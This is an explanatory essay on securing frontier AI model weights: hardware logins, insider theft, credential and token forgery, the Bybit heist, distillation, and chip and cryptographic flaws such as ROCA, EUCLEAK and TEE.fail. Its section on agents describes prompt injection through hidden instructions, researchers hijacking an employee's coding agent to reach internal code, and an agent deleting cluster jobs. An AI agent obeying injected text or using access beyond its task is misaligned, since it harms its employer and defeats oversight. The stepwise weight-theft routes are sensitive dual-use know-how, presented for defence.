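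A microphone or camera also gets around an output limit, because neither has to send anything over the company's network. This matters little for weights, which are far too large to photograph from a screen. Research ideas are much more exposed, since an engineer can photograph a design document in a minute or overhear its main points in a meeting.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers saw the case as a reason for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters article, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices similarly complained that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the code could see details of many projects unrelated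 to their own work.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Both accounts can be right, because a company may guard its weights closely while many employees can read much of what they would need to know to train a similar model. OpenAI also seems to be taking security more seriously, since a person familiar with the matter said that in August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

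### Why these cases can't give a rate

Nobody in these cases had to guess a PIN or extract a key from a chip. That fits the view that serious thieves usually come with a genuine credential, but the cases can't show how common such thefts are, because they are only the ones that investigators or researchers discovered and made public. The news rarely covers attackers who give up at the login page.

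A successful card program would also raise the share of thefts that involve genuine cards. Suppose attackers break into a network 100 times a year, 80 times with stolen passwords and 20 times through insiders or infected computers. If the organization replaces passwords with cards and stops all 80, insiders and infected computers will account for every remaining break-in. This would not mean the cards had failed, because the total would have fallen by 80 percent.

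An 80 percent reduction in intruders would be excellent for most organizations, but an AI company's weights are stolen if even one of the remaining 20 percent copies them. AI companies therefore have reason to use both hardware keys and limits on what a logged-in person can do.

### AI agents inside an employee's login

The CAC's designers planned for a person who logs in and then does the work. Employees at AI companies now hand much of the work to AI agents, which can act with the employee's own access:

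1. The employee inserts a card or touches a key, enters the PIN and logs in.
2. The server issues a session token, a piece of data that stands in for the login until it expires.
3. The employee gives an agent a task and lets it work inside the session.
4. The agent opens files, runs programs and sends requests, all with the employee's token.
5. For each request, the server checks the employee's permissions and records the employee's name.

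Both factors have worked correctly here, and no thief is involved. But the login can't show whether the employee wanted a given action, because the employee may not know the agent is taking it. An agent can misunderstand its task, as the one that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster may have done. It can also follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or document. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real outside targets during tests in July 2026, and that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about security months before their company's incident.

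An agent also makes broad access more dangerous, because it can read far more than a person can. AsiaOne's article suggests that the size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may have discouraged some spies, but an agent can search it quickly. The engineer in the recording case allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He could perhaps have found them by hand, but it would have taken longer and he might have had to ask colleagues.

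Researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, showed that an outsider could reach OpenAI's internal code through an employee's coding agent. Starting from a flaw in OpenAI's public community forum, they took over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's shared code repository, which gave the researchers access to it. This took less than 72 hours, according to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped without reading the source. In theory, they could also have reached any other services that employees had connected, such as email and Slack.

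The researchers did not reach any weights in the test or try to find out how much further they could go. But the test showed that an agent's standing access can be as useful to an intruder as the employee's card.

Fingerprints don't help here, because the right employee did log in. Requiring a touch for every action would help in principle, but an agent that makes 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day would need a touch about every 29 seconds, and the employee would soon touch the key without checking the request. A company could instead require a touch only for a few actions, such as copying weights or changing security settings, and show the employee exactly what the agent is asking to do. The display would have to be on a device that the agent can't control.

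Companies can also give each agent its own workload identity, with only the permissions its task needs. If an employee can read 500 repositories but the task involves two, an outsider who takes over the agent can read only those two. Investigators could also tell from the server's records which actions were the agent's. Plumb's article recommends separating what a coding agent can read from what it can change or merge into the main code. This protects the code from tampering, but a read-only agent can still leak what it reads.

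The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what access each task needs. An agent that stops every few minutes to ask for more is much less useful, so employees will be tempted to give it all the access they have. Permissions that expire when the task ends are a reasonable compromise, because they let employees be fairly generous.

Multi-party authorization still works if people do the approving, but it becomes much weaker if employees let their agents approve requests for them. If a hidden instruction has a 1 percent chance of fooling one agent, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling two agents that judged the request independently. But two copies of the same model reading the same text are likely to make the same mistake, so the chance of fooling both could be close to 1 in 100, and the second approval would then add little protection.

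## Whether an attacker can avoid the login

A company can require hardware keys at its main login and still lose its weights through a route that doesn't require one. RAND puts attacks that bypass the main security system in a separate category and lists three: exploiting a wrongly configured system, finding a less secure copy of the data, and using a weaker alternative login. Attackers can also steal or forge session tokens. The case for making the login the main barrier depends on closing all these routes.

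### Accounts that still accept a password

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds the background investigations of people who apply for security clearances. On May 7, 2014, an intruder logged in to its network with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out these investigations. The intruder installed malware and a backdoor, then copied the investigation files in July and August, according to Krebs on Security (2016). OPM was watching a different intruder at the time. It expelled that intruder on May 27 and believed its network was clean. It didn't find the first sign of the intruder who had used KeyPoint's credentials until April 2015.

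The thieves took background files on 21.5 million people and personnel records on 4.2 million, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). Federal rules already called for card logins, but 99 percent of OPM's users needed only a password, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The committee's investigators concluded that enforcing the card rule when OPM first learned of the threat could have "significantly delayed or mitigated" the breach. The investigators worked for the committee's Republican majority, which gave them a political reason to blame a Democratic administration's officials. But auditors had already reported in *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* that OPM did not require card logins.

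According to Krebs on Security, the committee concluded that two-factor authentication for remote logins "would have precluded continued access by the intruder," but that depends on when it was introduced. Before May 7, 2014, a card rule would have made the contractor's password useless, but a later rule would not have removed the backdoor. OPM adopted two-factor login for remote users in early 2015, and the theft of fingerprint data began on March 26 of that year, possibly after the new rule took effect.

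Theofanos and colleagues found that card logins ranged from 0 to 95 percent across federal agencies, with OPM near the bottom. According to ExecutiveGov, a later annual report put the figure at 81 percent of government users. Even 95 percent coverage protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can look for the people it misses. When attackers texted Cloudflare's staff in 2022, about 4 percent of those known to have received the message typed their passwords into the fake page. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees can still log in with only a password, and each has a 4 percent chance of doing the same, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. With 99 percent coverage, which leaves 10 such employees, the chance is still about one in three.

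The remedy is for the server to refuse passwords from everyone, including contractors and executives. Anyone whose key breaks is then locked out, and old software that can't handle keys stops working. This is easier for an AI company than for the government, because the company needs complete coverage only on the systems that lead to the weights.

### A replacement key by telephone

People lose keys, so every company needs a way to replace them, and an attacker can ask for a replacement too. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the bleach maker Clorox alleged that hackers got into its network in 2023 by phoning its help desk, which the contractor Cognizant ran. According to the complaint, the agents reset the caller's password and multi-factor login without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk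 tasks and was responsible for its own poor security.

Hardware keys alone don't stop an attacker who can persuade a help-desk agent to reset a login, because the agent may also register the attacker's own key. The attacker would then pass every later check with a genuine device.

A company could insist on an office visit and a fingerprint match, as the Defense Department does for forgotten CAC PINs, but anyone who works far from an office would lose a day or more. Giving each person two keys makes these visits rarer. In a company of 2,000 people where one key in 20 goes missing each year, about 100 people would need help if each had one key. If everyone had two keys and kept them apart, so that the losses were independent, only about five would lose both.

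A company can also limit the harm from a mistaken reset. It could restore an employee's email at once but withhold access to the weights for a day, and tell the employee's manager about the reset. The delay would give the real employee time to object, but a researcher who really had lost a key could not work on the model for a day.

### Forged session tokens

An attacker who steals the key that a central identity service uses to sign session tokens can forge tokens for any employee without logging in. Stealing a single token gives access to only one employee's session, until it expires.

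Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key in May and June 2023 to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers never logged in as the victims, so the victims' login methods made no difference.

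Two faults let the attacker open government mailboxes with the stolen key. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid in 2023. Microsoft's email software also failed to distinguish consumer keys from business ones, so it accepted tokens signed with the stolen key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. On June 15 it noticed odd access to its mail, using a log that Microsoft then offered only with a more expensive license. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed, but it later acknowledged that it had found no such file. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers got the key when the board finished its work in March 2024.

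Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, and the hackers almost immediately turned to phishing the same mailboxes. Hardware security keys would have helped against the phishing. The episode suggests that a capable group will use either phishing or forgery, depending on which works.

The usual remedy is to replace signing keys often and keep them in hardware that won't export them. If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key on schedule, it would have been useless by 2023, no matter how the hackers got it. But replacing keys can lock out legitimate users if the identity service starts signing with a new key before every application has the matching public key. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage.

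An AI company can reduce its dependence on the identity service by having the researcher's FIDO key sign each request for the weights. An attacker with a forged token could then still open email and documents but couldn't obtain the weights. The key-management service would need its own list of registered keys, and that list would need as much protection as the identity service's signing key.

### Passwords that belong to programs

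Cloudflare's hardware keys defeated the 2022 phishing attack, but programs have to log in without such keys. In October 2023, hackers broke into Okta, a company that provides login services, and obtained some of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced most of them. By its own account, published in February 2024, it failed to replace one access token and the passwords of three service accounts, which programs use, because it wrongly believed they were unused.

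The hackers tried the stolen credentials in November and got into Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug database and some of its source code. The attack did not involve employees' hardware keys. Cloudflare said the hackers reached no customer data. It then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, which suggests how many machine secrets a technology company has to track.

A company can start by listing every machine credential, with an owner and an expiry date. It can then replace stored passwords with short-lived workload identities tied to a chip in the machine. If a certificate expires after an hour, a thief who finds a forgotten one can't use it for long.

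When certificates are short-lived, a failure in the service that issues them can cause an outage. Suppose each machine renews a one-hour certificate after 30 minutes. If the issuing service fails, the first machines lose access 30 minutes later, and all of them lose it within the hour. On a training cluster, even the first few failures could halt the run and send it back to its last checkpoint. Longer lifetimes would give engineers more time to fix the service, but a thief could also use a stolen certificate for longer.

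### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. The theft succeeded even though Bybit required several people to approve a transfer with hardware devices, which seems a strong defense against a single stolen login. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group that it calls TraderTraitor.

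Bybit kept much of its customers' money in an offline "cold" wallet. Moving money out required signatures from at least three employees, who used a web application made by another company, Safe, to review each transfer. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* and Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe how the thieves got around it:

1. Early in February, they tricked a developer at Safe and took control of his workstation.
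2. They stole active session tokens for Safe's account with Amazon's cloud service. With these they could skip the multi-factor check. They worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid attention.
3. They replaced part of the code that Safe's website sent to its users' browsers. The new code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.
4. On February 21, Bybit's employees began a routine transfer to an online wallet. The web page showed the right amount and the right destination.
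5. When an employee approved it, the altered code sent a different transaction to the employee's hardware device for signing. It then put the original details back on the screen, so the next employee saw nothing wrong.
6. Once the thieves had enough signatures, they submitted the transaction. It handed control of the wallet to their own program, and they emptied it.

All the signatures were genuine. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that investigators found no break-in at Bybit. Safe at first found no sign of one in its systems either, according to Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025). The investigators later recovered the malicious code from the employees' computers and from a public archive of old web pages.

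Binding session tokens to a device would have made the theft harder at step 2. The developer's computer would hold a private key in a chip and use it to sign each request, so the cloud service would reject a stolen token sent from another machine. However, every application has to support the method, and people must log in again whenever they change computers. Malware on the original computer could still send requests from that machine.

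Shorter token lifetimes help less. A thief who steals a 12-hour token at a random moment can use it for six hours on average. With a one-hour token, the average is 30 minutes, which might still be enough to copy a two-terabyte model over a fast connection. Cutting the lifetime to 15 minutes would make users log in about 32 times in an eight-hour day, and malware that stayed on the computer could steal each new token.

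Commentators disagree about how much to blame the employees. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in the Communications of the ACM, quotes an expert who says the employees approved the transaction without verifying the details on their hardware devices, and CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that one signer admitted this. But BlockSec points out that hardware wallets generally couldn't interpret this type of transaction. Rivas and colleagues agree that the data was not human-readable. They note that one field, the type of operation, differed from an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had knowingly signed a transaction with the same unusual value that January.

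The design deserves most of the blame. A company can't rely on three busy people to spot one odd value in a block of code, especially if the value has been legitimate before. Requiring three signatures added little protection because all three employees relied on the same website. The danger was known, since attackers had used a similar trick four months earlier to steal about $50 million from another cryptocurrency company, Radiant Capital.

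### What the approver of a copy needs to see

A company that requires two people to approve each copy of its weights could lose a model in the same way. Both approvers might see a request to copy the model to a backup data center, while their keys sign a request to send it to a machine the thief controls. Most FIDO keys have no screen, so the approvers could not check on the key itself what they were signing.

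The approver's device must therefore show what it is about to sign, in words the approver can understand. It should derive those words from the data to be signed, not from a description sent by the laptop. For a request to copy weights, showing the model, the destination, the number of copies and the time the approval expires would cover most of what matters. The destination should appear as a familiar name from a list stored on the device, since people can't recognize a machine from a long string of random characters.

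Displaying requests clearly is easier for model weights than for cryptocurrency. Bybit's wallet could run almost any instruction, and Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, limited to transfers, could have displayed every request clearly. A key-management service could likewise accept only requests in one short format. It could also refuse requests to send weights to a destination that isn't on an approved list, even if they carry valid signatures, so a thief would have to change the list first.

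The Wilson Center also suggests delaying large withdrawals so that someone can review them. The thieves planted their code on February 19 and it took effect almost 47 hours later, according to The Daily Hodl (2025), so comparing the website with its approved version could have exposed the code in time. A day's delay would be a small inconvenience for an AI company if it copies its weights only a few times a year. The delay would be harder to accept in an emergency, such as a fire at a data center, when engineers need a new copy at once. Keeping an encrypted backup in a second building avoids the need for an emergency exception to the delay, which a thief could also use.

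### Copies outside the protected system

A thief has no reason to attack a well-guarded server if the same weights sit on a badly guarded one. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, the head of Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Neither leaker had to get past the developer's own login, because the developers had already handed over the files.

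Copies of the weights also build up inside a company. A 60-day training run that saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every three hours produces 480 of them, or nearly a petabyte. Some may remain in backups or on test servers long after the run ends, and a researcher may keep one for an unfinished experiment. The early checkpoints are poor models, but the last few are almost as valuable as the finished model.

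The remedy is an inventory that records where each copy of the weights is, who is responsible for it and when it must be deleted. Starting at SL2, RAND calls for companies to monitor copies across their networks. It treats keeping the copies in a few controlled places as a precondition for many other protections, since a company can't put a hardware check in front of a file it doesn't know about.

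Stray copies of a checkpoint are hard to find. A search for exact matches misses copies that someone has compressed or split, and a search for very large files also turns up training data and video. Encrypting every checkpoint as the cluster saves it is more reliable, because a forgotten copy is then unreadable without its key. This slows researchers down, since they can no longer copy a checkpoint to a convenient machine, and a deletion rule that is too broad could destroy a checkpoint they still need.

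### Imitations trained by paying customers

A customer can use a method called distillation to imitate a model without copying its weights. The customer sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a new model to give similar ones.

Distillation, which trains an imitation on a model's answers, doesn't reveal the original weights, because many different sets of weights can give the same answers. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by two weights. Weights of 2 and 6 turn an input of 5 into 60, and so do weights of 3 and 4, so someone who sees only the answers can learn that the product is 12 but not which pair produced it. The imitation may also differ from the original in size and design, and it tends to be weakest on subjects its makers didn't ask about. RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights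 themselves.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges from late 2024 onward. They describe shared premium subscriptions and a gray market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

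The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. But scale alone doesn't show how good the companies' models would have been without distillation. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 first came out in January 2025. The general accusation may well be right, but the details need more support than the agencies published.

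Hardware keys offer little protection here, because the customers have valid accounts. Requiring a key for each account would make subscriptions harder to share, but a large company can buy more keys. Output limits don't help much either, because five billion tokens of text come to about 20 gigabytes, and RAND's suggested SL4 limit would allow a one-terabyte model to output 50 gigabytes a year.

RAND's SL3 would cap the number of requests made with the same credentials, which would push a distiller to open more accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing the findings between companies. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training.

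Altered answers could hurt honest customers. Suppose 100 of a company's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It would flag about 1,000 honest accounts, so more than nine in ten of the accounts receiving worse answers would be honest. Asking flagged customers to verify their identity would be fairer, but it would also warn the distillers that the company had noticed them.

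## Whether the hardware keeps its keys secret

Cards, FIDO keys and approved servers all depend on a chip that uses a private key without revealing it. A thief who learns the key can sign challenges on his own computer without the chip, a PIN or a touch, which bypasses all the protections built around the device.

A chip can fail to keep its key secret by generating one that is too easy to work out, or by leaking a good one while using it. Chip makers cannot prevent someone from finding a faster way to calculate private keys from public ones, which would weaken every chip that uses the affected algorithm.

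### Weak keys on Estonia's identity cards

In October 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues published *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, which described a flaw now known as ROCA. The flaw was in software from the German chip maker Infineon that generated RSA keys. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. To save time, Infineon's software built its primes with a formula:

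prime = k × M + (the remainder when 65537ᵃ is divided by M)

The numbers k and a are random, and for a 2,048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes. If M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary prime above 7 could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but a prime from the formula could leave only 12 of them. The real M restricts the primes far more severely, which reveals enough about each prime for a known mathematical method to find the rest of it.

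The attacker needed only the public key, which a card sends to every server it logs in to. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take one processor at most about 140 years. Splitting that work across many rented machines would have cost $20,000 to $40,000.

Estonia had about 760,000 affected identity cards, which people used to sign documents and vote online. Breaking all of them would have cost at least $15 billion, which reduced the risk to an election. But an attacker could still profit from breaking a single card if its owner's signature was worth more than $40,000. The signature of an administrator who can release a frontier model's weights is worth more than that, since the weights cost far more to produce.

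The government suspended the cards' certificates in early November 2017. Holders could renew them online or at an office. Most did not need a new card, because the update switched their existing cards to elliptic-curve keys, which the chip already supported. Other products had no such update. Yubico replaced affected YubiKey 4 devices. Their FIDO logins were safe, but their smart-card function could generate weak RSA keys.

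A program can recognize a public key vulnerable to ROCA in under a millisecond, so a company can test every certificate it has issued. But chips with the flaw had passed official security evaluations and been in use for years before anyone outside Infineon reported it.

### YubiKeys that leaked while signing

A chip can generate a strong key and still leak it later. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on another piece of Infineon software, which many YubiKeys used to make elliptic-curve signatures.

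Each of these signatures needs a fresh secret number, k. The chip combines it with the private key d, a number h calculated from the message, and a number r that becomes part of the signature. It then finds a number s for which

s × k = h + r × d

where both sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number n. Anyone can see h, r and s. Take a toy case with d = 7, k = 5, h = 4 and r = 3. The right side is 4 + 21 = 25, so s is 5. Someone who learns that k was 5 can calculate 5 × 5 − 4 = 21, divide by 3, and get the private key, 7. Learning k for one signature is therefore as good as learning the key.

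The running time of Infineon's software varied slightly with k. Roche measured the variation from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, using about €11,000 of equipment. The attacker has to open the device, record its emissions for a few minutes while it signs, and then analyze the recordings. He also needs considerable expertise, and the victim's password or PIN to make the device sign.

This weakens one of the main arguments for hardware keys, that the owner will notice a theft. A skilled attacker could take a key from a hotel room, copy its secret and put the repaired device back. The owner would have no reason to report a theft, so nobody would revoke the key. But many FIDO keys keep a running count of their signatures, and a server that checks the count may detect the copy once both the original and the copy have been used.

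Yubico had replaced the Infineon code in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, but owners can't install new firmware on an existing YubiKey. A hardware-level fix meant replacing the device (Petersson, 2026, *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*). The restriction also prevents attackers from installing malicious firmware.

### Cheap devices that tap a server's memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption behind confidential computing. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

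Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the best known of these attacks, TEE.fail, in October 2025. Their interposer recorded the encrypted data passing to and from DDR5, the current type of server memory. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so an observer can see when a value repeats without breaking the encryption. The researchers used these repetitions to work out k while an Intel processor was signing, then calculated the processor's attestation key with the equation above.

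With the stolen key, the researchers could forge attestation reports that passed as coming from a genuine, fully updated machine. They also made an unprotected NVIDIA accelerator appear to be protected. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attacker needs administrator control of the server and access to its memory slots.

WireTap, published earlier that month by largely the same team, extracted an Intel attestation key from a server with the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also attacked DDR4 systems. It used a $50 interposer that secretly redirected memory addresses, and it worked against both Intel and AMD.

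| Attack | What the attacker needs | Approximate cost | Affected products | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | The public key | $20,000–40,000 per 2,048-bit key | Infineon-based identity cards, security chips and some YubiKeys | New keys from sound software, or a new device |
| EUCLEAK | The opened device for a few minutes, and a password or PIN | €11,000 of equipment | YubiKey 5 before firmware 5.7, and other products with the same Infineon code | A new device |
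| TEE.fail | The server's memory slots and administrator control | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | No complete fix for existing processors |
| Battering RAM | The server's memory slots | $50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | No complete fix for existing processors |

Processors could defeat these attacks by encrypting the same data differently each time and checking that nobody has altered or replayed it. These protections take extra memory and time, and they require new chips.

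### A badge in a pocket and a rack in a rented building

For a badge, ROCA was the most serious of these flaws because a thief could exploit it without ever coming near the badge. EUCLEAK matters mainly to the few people whose keys can release weights. They can reduce the risk cheaply by replacing old devices and keeping the new ones with them. A thief who has an employee's PIN and a few minutes with the device could often log in with it instead of taking it apart.

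The memory attacks don't affect a badge, but they are a serious problem for a rack in a rented data center. The building's owner employs people who can open the servers, and some of them may control the software too. One extracted key could be enough to steal a model:

1. The thief copies the encrypted weights from storage.
2. He extracts the attestation key from one approved server.
3. He sends the key server a false report in that machine's name.
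4. The key server releases the decryption key to a program he controls.

A policy that lists individual machines rejects a key from a server the thief bought himself, but it doesn't help if he can reach a server on the list. The company can keep the list short, lock the racks in a cage with cameras, and remove from the list any machine that someone opens. Intel can also revoke a leaked key once someone knows it has leaked.

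The accelerators are harder to tap this way because their main memory sits in the same package as the processor, leaving no socket for an interposer. But an attacker who can fool the key server doesn't need to tap the accelerator.

### The algorithms that today's devices use

Even a chip that leaks nothing depends on mathematics that nobody has proved secure. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number of steps along a curve, and the public key is the point where they end. All published methods for finding the number of steps from the end point are very slow. P-256 and P-384 are standard curves named for the bit length of the numbers they use, and Ed25519 is a signature method that uses a different curve of about 256 bits.

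| Device | Algorithms for login or attestation |
|---|---|
| CAC | Mostly RSA-2048 |
| PIV card | RSA-2048, RSA-3072, P-256 or P-384 |
| YubiKey 5 as a FIDO key | P-256 on all; Ed25519 from firmware 5.2; P-384 from firmware 5.6 |
| Most older TPMs (security chips in computers) | RSA-2048 and P-256 |
| Intel server processors | P-256 |
| AMD server processors and NVIDIA accelerators | P-384 |

The YubiKey entries come from Petersson, and the TPM entry comes from Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026). A YubiKey that supports P-384 won't necessarily use it, because each website or service decides which algorithms to accept. A company that runs its own key-management service can require P-384.

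### How far RSA factoring has come

The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when AI coding agents helped break it twice. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19.

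An 896-bit key may sound almost halfway to 2,048 bits, but the work grows much faster than the length. For a large number N, the best published method takes time roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula the 896-bit number took about seven times as much work as the 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much again, which fits Weis's warning that such keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors. A 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. If attackers' computing power doubled every year and the method stayed the same, they would need about 35 years to catch up.

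To set the September records, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, so the records are not evidence of a better method. A CAC with a sound RSA-2048 key is therefore still far beyond published attacks. A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one.

### What governments and AI companies said in December 2026

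The risk to elliptic curves became more pressing on December 2, 2026, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

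Neither document identifies a broken algorithm, but the NSA's guidance tells operators to look for several kinds it doesn't approve, such as Ed25519's family and all elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. For certificate authorities' top-level keys, the NSA accepts RSA-3072 or P-384 as a baseline and says RSA-2048 may be necessary for some older systems.

On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to switch to them faster. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that it named none of them as affected. When NIST said it was confident, it was referring to research that Anthropic had published on November 30, not to the private disclosures.

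That published research, on the lattice mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, caused some confusion. Outside cryptographers found that the new attack would need even more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice research and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies do not say there which algorithms are affected. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to move critical systems sooner.

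They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models. That makes sense, because a thief who stole the weights of a model that can find such weaknesses might use it to find them.

### The inference that P-256 is weaker

Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithm is affected. On December 2, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic software for the programming language Go, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. He based this mainly on the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

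Hurst (2026) disagreed the same day, in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, about how much can be inferred from the list. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA-3072, so the agency might have written the same list even if there were no new attack.

This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the NSA makes an exception for RSA-2048 and not for P-256. Garrett pointed out on December 4 that NIST rates P-256 as equal in strength to RSA-3072, which should make it stronger than RSA-2048. He acknowledged that the reason could be innocent, such as old equipment that can handle only RSA-2048.

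Google's response is harder to dismiss. It announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 3, 2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. Garrett notes that Chrome will continue to trust their RSA-2048 keys. Google would be unlikely to impose such a short deadline on the whole web if it thought P-256 was as strong as ever.

The most direct claim is secondhand. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) inferred on December 3 that someone had found a weakness in elliptic curves, and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 "was broken." He did not know the details, and he warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a real system.

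There is less agreement about RSA. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin infers from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that the AI systems have made no progress on factoring (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected (reported in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Prince may know more than Bellovin, or he may have been giving cautious advice.

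The evidence as a whole makes a weakness in P-256 likely, but it gives almost no indication of how much computation an attack would take. The best published method needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the number of possible keys. Petersson cites outside speculation that a new method might need between 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁵ steps. An attacker with 100,000 accelerators, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about two days for the lower figure and about 12,000 years for the higher one, even if the work could be divided perfectly.

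The speculation helps explain why P-384 could still be acceptable. If an attack on P-256 took 2⁸⁵ steps, that would be roughly the cube root of the number of possible keys. A cube-root attack on P-384 would still take 2¹²⁸ steps, the strength that P-256 was supposed to have.

### What a weaker curve would mean for model weights

An affordable attack on P-256 would resemble ROCA on a much larger scale. The attacker would need a public key but not the device. Servers that accept FIDO logins store those public keys, and Petersson notes that copies may end up in backups and logs. Hiding them wouldn't help much, because anyone with a signature and the signed message can usually narrow the public key down to a few candidates.

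Petersson quotes Mozilla's cryptographers, who describe a possible "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets, which surely include the people who can release a frontier model's weights. An attack that costs millions of dollars is probably not worth mounting for an ordinary employee's email.

Intel's certificates for its processors also depend on P-256, which gives attestation a more concentrated weakness. An attacker who worked out one of Intel's certificate-signing keys could create convincing identities for machines that don't exist. A key server that accepts only listed machines would reject these identities, but the attacker could instead target a listed machine's own key. If the inference about P-256 is right, an old CAC with an RSA-2048 key may currently be safer against this kind of attack than a newer FIDO key or an Intel server.

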